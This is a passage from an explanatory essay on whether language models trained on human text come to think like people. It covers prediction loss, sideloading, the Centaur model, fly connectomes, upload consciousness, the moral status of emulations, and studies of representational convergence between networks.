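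## Whether training on human output copies the mind behind it

Cannell claims that language models are partial distillations of human minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this. Both arguments depend on what a network has to learn to predict human text well. Part of the answer follows from how training scores predictions.

### What the prediction loss rewards

Suppose a waiter asks Alice what she would like to drink. She answers "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" the other 10%, and a model has to predict her answer. The penalty for each answer is its log-probability score from pre-training with the sign reversed. A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.105 when she says "tea" and 2.303 when she says "coffee". The average penalty is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy:

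$$L(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true probability of answer $x$ and $q(x)$ is the model's. This model's loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. A more confident model that gives "tea" 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.470, because its loss is so large when Alice occasionally has coffee. A model that gives each drink 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

With only two answers, let $p$ be the true probability of "tea" and $q$ the model's. As $q$ changes, the slope of the loss is

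$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

which is negative while $q$ is below $p$ and positive once it is above. The loss therefore falls until $q$ equals $p$ and then rises. The same is true for any number of answers, because the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first part is Alice's unpredictability, which no model can remove. The second part measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and Alice's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities are the same.

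Predicting some text perfectly would take far more than human ability. Yudkowsky's example is a web page that lists a hash, a scrambled code computed from a text, followed by the text itself. Computing the hash is easy, but working backwards is practically impossible. Whoever made the page started with the text, whereas a model reading from left to right would have to work out the text from the hash. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models came to think like people in order to solve such a different problem.

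A critic replied that we can't infer much about what a real network learns from a best score it can't reach. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but nobody learns to do it. A network has limited capacity, and the most compact way to predict someone's regular mistakes may often be to reproduce the process that causes them.

### Two ways to make the same mistakes

Tom adds on paper, column by column from the right, and forgets to carry one time in ten. For 36 + 59, he answers 95 with probability 0.9 and 85 with probability 0.1. One model of Tom adds the columns as he does and drops the carry one time in ten. Another finds the exact sum by a different method, then subtracts 10 one time in ten. Both models give Tom's answers the right probabilities, so both have a loss of 0.325, and the loss does not favor either. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model that subtracts 10 only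 simulates Tom, while the one that carries could emulate him, at least at the level of written digits.

More of Tom's sums might separate the two. Suppose the model that takes away 10 has also learned to take away 100 one time in ten when the tens column produces a carry. The model would then match Tom on many sums, but not on 167 + 238 = 405, where the tens column produces a carry only because it receives one from the units. If Tom forgets the carry from the units, he writes 9 in the tens column and has no other carry to forget, so he may answer 405, 395 or 305, but never 295. The model makes both errors, and so answers 295, one time in a hundred.

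Enough data would reveal this difference, but it adds only about 0.01 to the loss on this sum, and many sums don't show it. Training could also correct the difference by adding an exception to the model's rules instead of teaching the model to carry.

New kinds of problems can distinguish the models faster. If Tom adds 1 hour 45 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes, he may get 3 hours 15 minutes because he forgot to carry the hour. A model that also drops the carry would make the same mistake if it used the same routine for times. If a model has instead learned to subtract 10 or 100, nothing in that rule would make it lose an hour.

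Including Tom's working in the data would also help. A model would then have to predict the small 1s he writes above the columns, and once it had written them out, it could use them to reach the answer much as he does. This is a reason to expect models to pick up some human methods from worked solutions, though Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe carrying without doing it. If two models give the same probabilities in every testable situation, researchers can't tell them apart by their outputs and would have to look inside, for example by altering a pattern that seems to represent the carry and checking whether the answer changes by 10.

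### Predicting Alice and Bob

As with the bar transcript, a predictor that doesn't know who is speaking has to average over the candidates. Suppose the waiter's notes don't name the speaker, who is equally likely to be Alice or Bob. Alice answers "tea" 90% of the time and Bob 20%, so the best prediction is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

If the speaker does say "tea", the probability that it is Alice rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The best prediction for the same person's next order is then

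$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.77$$

Neither Alice nor Bob orders tea 55% or 77% of the time. After five orders of tea in a row, the model would assign a probability of almost 100% to the speaker being Alice, and very close to 90% to the next order being tea.

The same calculation shows how a model that matches neither person can still imitate one convincingly. If it generates the orders itself, it starts with "tea" 55% of the time, treats that answer as evidence of who is ordering, and then says "tea" again 77% of the time. Over a long conversation it settles into ordering like Alice or like Bob, with equal probability. Its transcripts would be statistically identical to ones in which a coin toss decided whether Alice or Bob did the ordering. But the model chooses each drink by inferring which person is ordering, and Alice doesn't choose hers that way.

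### Attempts to copy particular people

Someone modeling one person can remove most of this uncertainty by telling the model who is speaking. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes making a "sideload" of a living person by giving an ordinary language model a book-length prompt about them, then having them correct the results. Turchin made one of himself in about a month.

Turchin ranked facts about himself by how well they predict his behaviour. His age, birthplace and first language went near the top. He remembers the name of his school literature teacher only when someone asks, so facts like that belong in a separate memory file that the model can search. Another file contained chat logs, from which the model could learn his style.

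Turchin estimated that the sideload got 70% of the facts about his life right and captured 20% of his style and personality, but had almost no ability to come up with brilliant ideas of its own. He also estimated that everything he could write down from memory would fill 10,000 pages, and that the sideload covered about 10% of this. Turchin and Sitelew suggest that a language model's tendency to make things up could be useful, since people often make confident false claims too. But a good copy of Turchin would have to make the same false claims he does.

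These are one man's judgements of his own model from 2024. Newer models can probably use a long prompt better, but they can't recover what the prompt leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, because a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain. Turchin's 10,000 pages would come to perhaps 20 megabytes. Detailed images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, about 100 trillion times as much. Most of that data would be irrelevant to who the person is, so the ratio greatly exaggerates the gap, but nobody knows how much could safely be discarded.

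Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated many more people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves.

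Models given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics reached about 71% on the same scale. Much of the accuracy therefore came from information about the kind of person answering, and the interview improved on that. The models were also worse at predicting behavior in economic games, where participants decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger.

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), which introduced upload necessity, also proposes a way to learn an emulation of a person. Wyeth accepts that predicting a person can be harder than behaving like them. An imitator needs to produce only one answer, but a predictor has to work out how likely each possible answer is. This may favour something like Yudkowsky's actress over a simple copy. But if the person were completely predictable, a single run of a good copy would give the correct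 prediction, and the actress would lose this advantage.

Wyeth therefore suggests giving the network recordings from people's brains to make them easier to predict. The network might then just detect what the person had already decided, so it would have to be given increasingly old recordings as training went on. Wyeth would train the network from scratch, because a large existing model might end up much smarter than the person if the method failed. The main obstacle is that people respond to their surroundings, and the network would have to learn about the person without also having to predict everything around them. Even a good copy would gradually become less like the original as the two had different experiences.

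Wyeth proposes a plan but reports no results. The plan would provide much more information for training about the mechanism behind a person's behaviour than sideloading would, but it would require brain-recording technology that is still limited.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to model human choices in general by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on psychological experiments written out in words. In one experiment, the participant lands on a mountain, sees two lamps, rubs one and receives no coins. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the data contained more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

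*Centaur* (2024), named after the resulting model, reports that the extra training reduced the average prediction loss on new data from 0.58 to 0.44. This means that the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from $e^{-0.58}$, or 56%, to $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%. In a separate test, Centaur predicted human responses correctly 64% of the time but artificial ones only 35%. People in the original study had also predicted human responses better than artificial ones. This suggests that the model had learned something specific to human behaviour.

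Even a critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, acknowledges that Centaur predicts individual choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, so the disagreement is about what that success shows.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on tasks outside its training range. People can usually remember about seven digits, but Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond. According to teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, the model either remembered a whole list or lost all of it, whereas a person usually forgets some of the items. The slides also note that the model was instructed to have perfect memory, so its recall may partly have come from following that instruction,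 though a person given the same instruction would still have forgotten most of the digits.

Centaur also has trouble generating behaviour without a person's choices to follow. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes this from predicting behaviour. Centaur can predict someone's tenth choice from the nine they have already made, but to generate behaviour it has to build on its own earlier choices. If people in an experiment usually stick with the same lamp but occasionally try another, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right, but it would never switch lamps when generating its own choices.

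Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way and found that its behaviour resembled the range of behaviour in the human population. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that Centaur's behaviour systematically diverged from human data. The paper concludes that Centaur is a significant step towards predicting people but not yet a reliable substitute for them in experiments.

Other critics doubt that better predictions would help. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could fit data that had nothing to do with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that judging systems only by their outputs would fail to distinguish one that thinks from one that doesn't. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue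 one but works differently. The models of Tom illustrate the same problem, and Centaur's strange memory suggests that Centaur has it too. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes another study suggesting that Centaur had mostly become very good at memorising patterns.

Centaur can still help scientists find regularities in human behaviour, even if it produces those regularities differently from the way people do. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose, using experiments in which 25 simulated participants made about 96 choices each. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with real people and concluded that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans.

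### Copying brains in 2025 and 2026

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's mechanism directly instead of inferring it from outputs, but it is much less advanced than language modelling. In late 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously and distinguished individual cells. The best recordings covered about half the neurons of a tiny worm and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and they were usually too slow to catch individual signals. Researchers had complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for worms and fruit flies. The largest mapped piece of human brain was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

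Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the next step, a simplified model of a fly brain controlling a simulated body. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the body has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain and movement commands back to the body. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then continues to the food and eats.

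However, the emulated brain only gives commands such as turning or speeding up. Separate controllers move the legs, and they learned to walk by imitating real flies, so this brain emulation relies partly on imitation. The simulated fly's vision has little effect on what it does, and the model mostly leaves out hunger, hormones and learning. Eon Systems warns against taking the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

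In September 2026, scientists at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and elsewhere published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed a version of this map in 2025, so it marks less progress since then than its publication date suggests. A preliminary zebrafish dataset may be more important for emulation, because it combines the wiring and activity of the same animal's brain. Such data was exceptionally rare in 2025.

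The new fly map inspired videos of virtual flies trading cryptocurrency and playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the systems behind these videos and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the demo with Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that the system had learned one track too closely to play others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, and this program may have produced most of the behavior. As with Tom's arithmetic, we can't tell from a good score how the player got it.

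A connectome also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Mineault explains that it shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not exactly how strong each connection is or how long a signal takes to cross it. The simplest fly simulations give every neuron the same properties and set the overall strength of the connections by trial and error.

Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the fly map took 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, mapping one human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. AI is reducing the checking people have to do, so this isn't a forecast. Even so, Januszewski and Jain describe modelling a human brain as out of reach.

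### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers uses gradual uploading to argue that a perfect upload would be conscious. As devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, the person keeps behaving normally and insists that nothing has changed. Their consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade or remain.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single neuron, or even a tiny part of one, would make the difference between rich experience and none. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, say, but sincerely believe that they still saw in colour. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain. It would then be an "organizational invariant", meaning that two systems with the same causal organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. Although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulation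 of a conscious system would therefore be conscious, just as a simulated computer is still a computer.

Chalmers's argument assumes that artificial parts can do everything relevant that neurons do. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological could also accept that a person's experience would gradually fade as their neurons were replaced. The person would keep saying the same things, even if they were no longer true, because the organisation that produced the words had not changed. To rule this out, Chalmers has to rely on the judgement that nobody could be so wrong about their own experience.

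Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to a language model trained on somebody's writing, because the model doesn't preserve the organisation of that person's brain. No series of small replacements leads from the brain to the network. The model that takes away 10 from Tom's sums gives exactly the answers he does, but no part of it does what his carrying does. A successful imitation might still be conscious for some other reason, since the argument doesn't show that only human organisation can support experience.

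In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines an extreme case, a book with a page for every possible five-minute message in Chinese, each page giving a suitable reply. The book would need about $10^{1000}$ pages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who looked up the right page could reply like a Chinese speaker, although finding a page is nothing like what happens in a speaker's brain. Schwitzgebel cautions that it isn't obvious that such a system would understand nothing, but replying like a speaker wouldn't show that it understood anything.

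Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines technicians copying Dave's brain without damaging it. Dave would still be there, so the upload seems to be somebody else. If so, it is hard to explain why destroying the original brain would turn the upload into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. The case for a sideload being the same person is much weaker, because a sideload keeps neither the brain nor most of the memories.

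### Mimics and moral status

People usually judge whether others have feelings by how they behave. Schwitzgebel argues that this is less reliable for AI because developers have made it to resemble us. Birds learn to avoid the wing pattern of monarch butterflies, which are poisonous. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because birds avoid it, so anyone who knows this can't conclude from the pattern that a viceroy is poisonous. Similarly, a person who says "Hello!" normally means to greet you, but a simple program prints "Hello!" because a programmer chose a word that people would recognise.

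The effect on the evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{experience})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no experience})}$$

Suppose a creature in pain complains 90% of the time, and one that feels nothing complains 1% of the time. A complaint then multiplies the odds that the creature is in pain by 90. But if training on human complaints would make a system complain 90% of the time whether or not it felt pain, its complaint doesn't change the odds.

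Schwitzgebel would therefore give visiting aliens the benefit of the doubt, even if they spoke English less well than a chatbot, because nobody had designed them to sound like us. His argument leaves open the possibility that a mimic has what it imitates. Children learn to speak partly by imitation, but we have other reasons to think they have feelings. For an AI, such reasons might come from its internal workings, or from behaviour that its training would not tend to produce.

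By this standard, a sideload's behaviour is particularly poor evidence. Turchin adjusts his until it sounds more like him, and people who know him help judge the result. An emulation built from a brain scan would behave like the original because its parts worked like the original's, so its complaints would be better evidence. They would be weaker evidence if engineers had adjusted the emulation until it behaved convincingly, as they might well do when guessing the connection strengths that a scan leaves out.

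If emulations are conscious, making them safe could involve serious cruelty. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind comes to work much like a human one, but she isn't an upload because she copies no one in particular. To test her, the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory and alters her brain. It also makes her afraid whenever she has thoughts it doesn't want, until she stops having them.

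Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would be grossly wrong if done to a human, and that advanced successors to today's language models could suffer similar wrongs if they merit moral consideration. They think it may be possible to align such systems ethically, but want developers to delay creating them until these problems are resolved.

It is harder to say whether imitations merit that consideration. Emma is organised like a human brain, which is a reason to think her fear is real, but a sideload might describe fear in the same words without being organised that way. Turchin and Sitelew presume that sideloads aren't conscious, yet they list possible suffering and the ethics of switching a sideload off among the drawbacks of making one.

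## Whether separately trained networks come to represent the world alike

A network could end up with human concepts without copying people. If one set of concepts describes the world best, any capable learner might find it, whether it learned from text, photographs or childhood experience. Machines and people would then group and relate things in similar ways. Researchers can test part of this idea by comparing the representations of networks that different teams trained separately.

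### Two hypotheses about shared concepts

John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) set out a project to test one version of this idea. The hypothesis starts from the claim that a few facts about a thing usually account for almost all of its effects on distant things. A driver needs to know a lorry's position, size and speed, but not the position of each bolt. Wentworth claims that people's concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds would learn approximately the same ones. If so, Wentworth argues, AI alignment becomes dramatically simpler, because an AI would reliably learn roughly the concepts we use. Wentworth adds that science could hardly work as it does unless such summaries were often available.

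One reader of Wentworth's post replied that the success of science shows only that such concepts are useful, not that they are unique. Rival schools of scientists often explain the same phenomenon with different theories. Everyday concepts can also differ. Cooks group tomatoes with vegetables while botanists group them with fruit, and both groupings are useful.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that objects cast on the wall. A photograph of a horse and a sentence about a horse are like two shadows of the same animal, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text might arrive at the same representation of horses.

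"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to represent the world alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to settle on a needlessly complicated one of its own.

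Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. After enough training, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ is, apart from a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If knives turn up in 1% of scenes, forks in 1% and both in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is ln 50, or about 3.9. A network that sees photographs and one that reads descriptions would both reach this figure, provided that everything has exactly one picture and one name. Real pictures and words don't pair up so neatly. Huh and colleagues accept that language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw a belief in freedom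 of speech.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models, which learn from images, and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. However, the highest matching score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match.

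### Measuring similarity

Suppose two tiny networks each have a layer with a single neuron, so that each layer encodes an item as one number.

| | Lion | Tiger | Banjo | Guitar | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

One way to compare them is to count shared nearest neighbours, which is how Huh and colleagues got their 0.16. For each item $i$, researchers list its $k$ closest items in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and find what fraction of the two lists overlaps. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

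$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

In both networks, the lion's nearest neighbour is the tiger, the banjo's is the guitar and the car's is the bus, so the score with $k = 1$ is 1, the highest possible.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the pairwise relations at once, including those between distant items. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar every item is to every other. In this example, the similarity of two items is the product of their positions, measured from the average position of 10.5. The lion and the tiger get (−10.5) × (−9.5) = 99.75 in network A, but (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 in network B. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the two tables, then

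$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_B(i,j)^2}}$$

This would be 1 if the tables were the same or differed only in scale. Here it is about 0.25 because, although the two networks have the same neighbourhoods, network A has the instruments in the middle of its overall layout and network B has the animals there.

### Scores that arise by chance

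Even unrelated networks get scores above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that the average neighbour overlap between them is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The average overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, because each of an item's neighbours in one network has $k$ chances in $n-1$ of being among its neighbours in the other. For the six items above, that is 1/5. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture–caption pairs and ten neighbours, which gives 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Their top score of 0.16 is low, but it is about 16 times what two unrelated layers would get on average.

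The chance level for CKA depends on the networks themselves. A wide layer, with many neurons, has more ways to vary, and so more ways to resemble another layer by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after random pairing as

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two layers' activity varies. With 1,024 items, two layers with 50 effective dimensions would score about 0.05 by chance, and two with 500 would score about 0.49. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so they can appear to converge even if they have nothing in common.

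Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Deeper networks get higher top scores because researchers make more comparisons, just as the highest of ten die rolls averages about 5.8 while a single roll averages 3.5.

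Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order but shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a bishop. Then they repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold $\tau$ that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time, and convert the original score $s$ into

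$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A network's score of 0.50 becomes 0.44 after correction if its threshold is 0.10, but only 0.09 if its threshold is 0.45. On random data, this correction reduced the scores to zero whatever the networks' width or depth.

They then repeated the picture–caption comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the plotted scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other measures of overall layout also lost most of their trend, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Among pairs of video and language models, neighbour overlap also increased with the language model's ability, but only when the video model was large enough.

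Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things, and say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. Two networks with exactly the same layout would also have the same neighbours, but networks can have the same neighbours and different layouts, as networks A and B do.

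### How fine the agreement is

Two networks may find the same nearest neighbours among 1,024 items without representing those items very similarly. If a collection contains only two pictures of cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour, however a network represents cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection that large, a vision model might match a picture of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car.

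The overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and in one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap within pairs of vision models and pairs of language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

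Some of this fall comes from the method, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection. In tests by Shi and colleagues, each doubling of the number of images cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. The overlap fell by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by under 1% for language models of the same design and size trained from different random seeds. So networks can agree on fine details, but they seem to need similar training to do so.

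More detailed captions didn't close the gap between vision and language either. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but the match stopped improving between 100 and 250. Recent language models also didn't continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. As the models got better at tests of reasoning and knowledge, their match with vision levelled off, although the trend partly continued on simpler tests of language. People learn from both sight and language, so it isn't obvious whether vision networks or language networks would make finer distinctions more the way people do.

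### Structure, distance and the choice of test

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether agreement stops at local neighbourhoods. It notes that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers the whole layout and takes account of distances. To separate these two differences, the researchers joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. This measure covers the whole layout without requiring distances to match.

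All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on global structure as well as on neighbours. However, a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Networks A and B share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours, such as the lion and the tiger. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by real vision and language models were of this kind. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but did not clearly increase with model size. The trees therefore mostly repeat the result for neighbours.

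You and colleagues also tested distances, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w = e^{-|\ln(d_A/d_B)|/\tau}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and $\tau$ now sets how much mismatch the test tolerates. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when $\tau$ is 0.01. At the stricter setting, only 5.8% of the neighbour agreement and 5.5% of the tree agreement remained. Such low figures are unsurprising for a test that gives almost no credit to a 10% difference. It is more informative that larger models' advantage shrank as the test became stricter, which suggests that exact distances are not converging in the way that neighbours are.

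Shi and colleagues try to fit these results into one scheme by ordering the tests from strong to weak, so that passing one guarantees passing the weaker ones. If two networks have all the same distances, for example, they must rank those distances in the same order, and if they do that, they must also have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. In this scheme, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of match, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker tests. Studies that apply different tests to the same networks can therefore reach different conclusions without any of the measurements being wrong.

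The scheme also reveals a possible flaw in the shuffling test. When researchers report the best score from all pairs of layers, the layers with the most effective dimensions tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. The LLaMA-1 comparison used only three model sizes, so these correlations are weak evidence of any trend. But the results do weaken the case that global convergence has disappeared, and Shi and colleagues consider the question open.

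Such choices can affect neighbour overlap too. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activity values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of another model family, BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap fell as models got larger, instead of rising.

Training can also leave distances undetermined. Shi and colleagues trained simple networks to compress data and reconstruct it, starting from different random weights. Without a penalty for large weights, none of the 48 pairs of networks they compared agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however much data was used. With the penalty, the networks agreed reliably once they had enough data. This counts against the idea that the world alone determines a network's concepts, because the data came from the same source in both cases and only the training method changed. However, ordinary image-recognition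 networks did not always fit this pattern. With enough images, they agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

### Before and after an answer

Two networks could encode a question alike and still work out the answer differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such a difference in 14 language models, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took each model's point of decision to be the earliest layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

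Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of encoding questions but not of reasoning about them. The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If networks became alike by representing reality correctly, we would expect the reverse. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

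These figures need some caution because the CKA scores are uncorrected. In the same test, untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864 with one another, while trained ones averaged 0.612. Much of the similarity before the decision could therefore come from the models' shared design rather than anything they learned. Usama and Chang also report a score of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The size of the drop may depend heavily on how one divides the layers.

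Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped the tokens in each layer of a model by similar activity, then checked whether tokens grouped together in one model were also grouped together in another. The groupings matched well between Qwen models of different sizes, but only weakly between Qwen and other families. Groups shared by English and Mandarin were strongest in Qwen, weaker in Llama and absent in GPT-2, an older model used as the English-only comparison. A network may thus need suitable training before it represents two languages' words for water as the same concept.

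### Agreement with one another and agreement with people

Even a perfect match between two networks would not show what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the system mistakes the horse for a dog, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog in those conditions. Finding the same pattern in another network wouldn't show which of these it represents. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to know what the rest of the system does with the pattern, much as Benson-Tilsen argues that a belief needs a mind that can act on it.

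Networks could also develop similar representations because they learn from similar material. Two students who learn about England from the same Agatha Christie novels may both come to think murder is common in English villages, but their agreement is weak evidence of what England is like or how English people think. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. They can learn some human concepts from this material, but their similarity needn't come from the structure of the world. The same problem applies to the overlap between vision and language models, because people produced both the pictures and the captions.

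Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and so may build human-like systems even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Most of the networks in these studies are also transformers, a single family of designs, which makes them a narrow sample of the "wide variety of cognitive architectures" in Wentworth's hypothesis. Including brains would widen the sample, and comparing networks with human judgements and brain recordings can test whether their representations are converging with people's as well as with one another's.

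## How closely networks' concepts match people's

Psychologists study human concepts by asking people to compare, describe and sort things, and more recently by scanning their brains. Researchers now give networks the same tasks. The networks' answers match people's closely on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them what to compare, so their choices show which features they notice. Given a fire engine, a lorry and a tomato, most people would probably pick the tomato, but some would pick the lorry because the other two are red.

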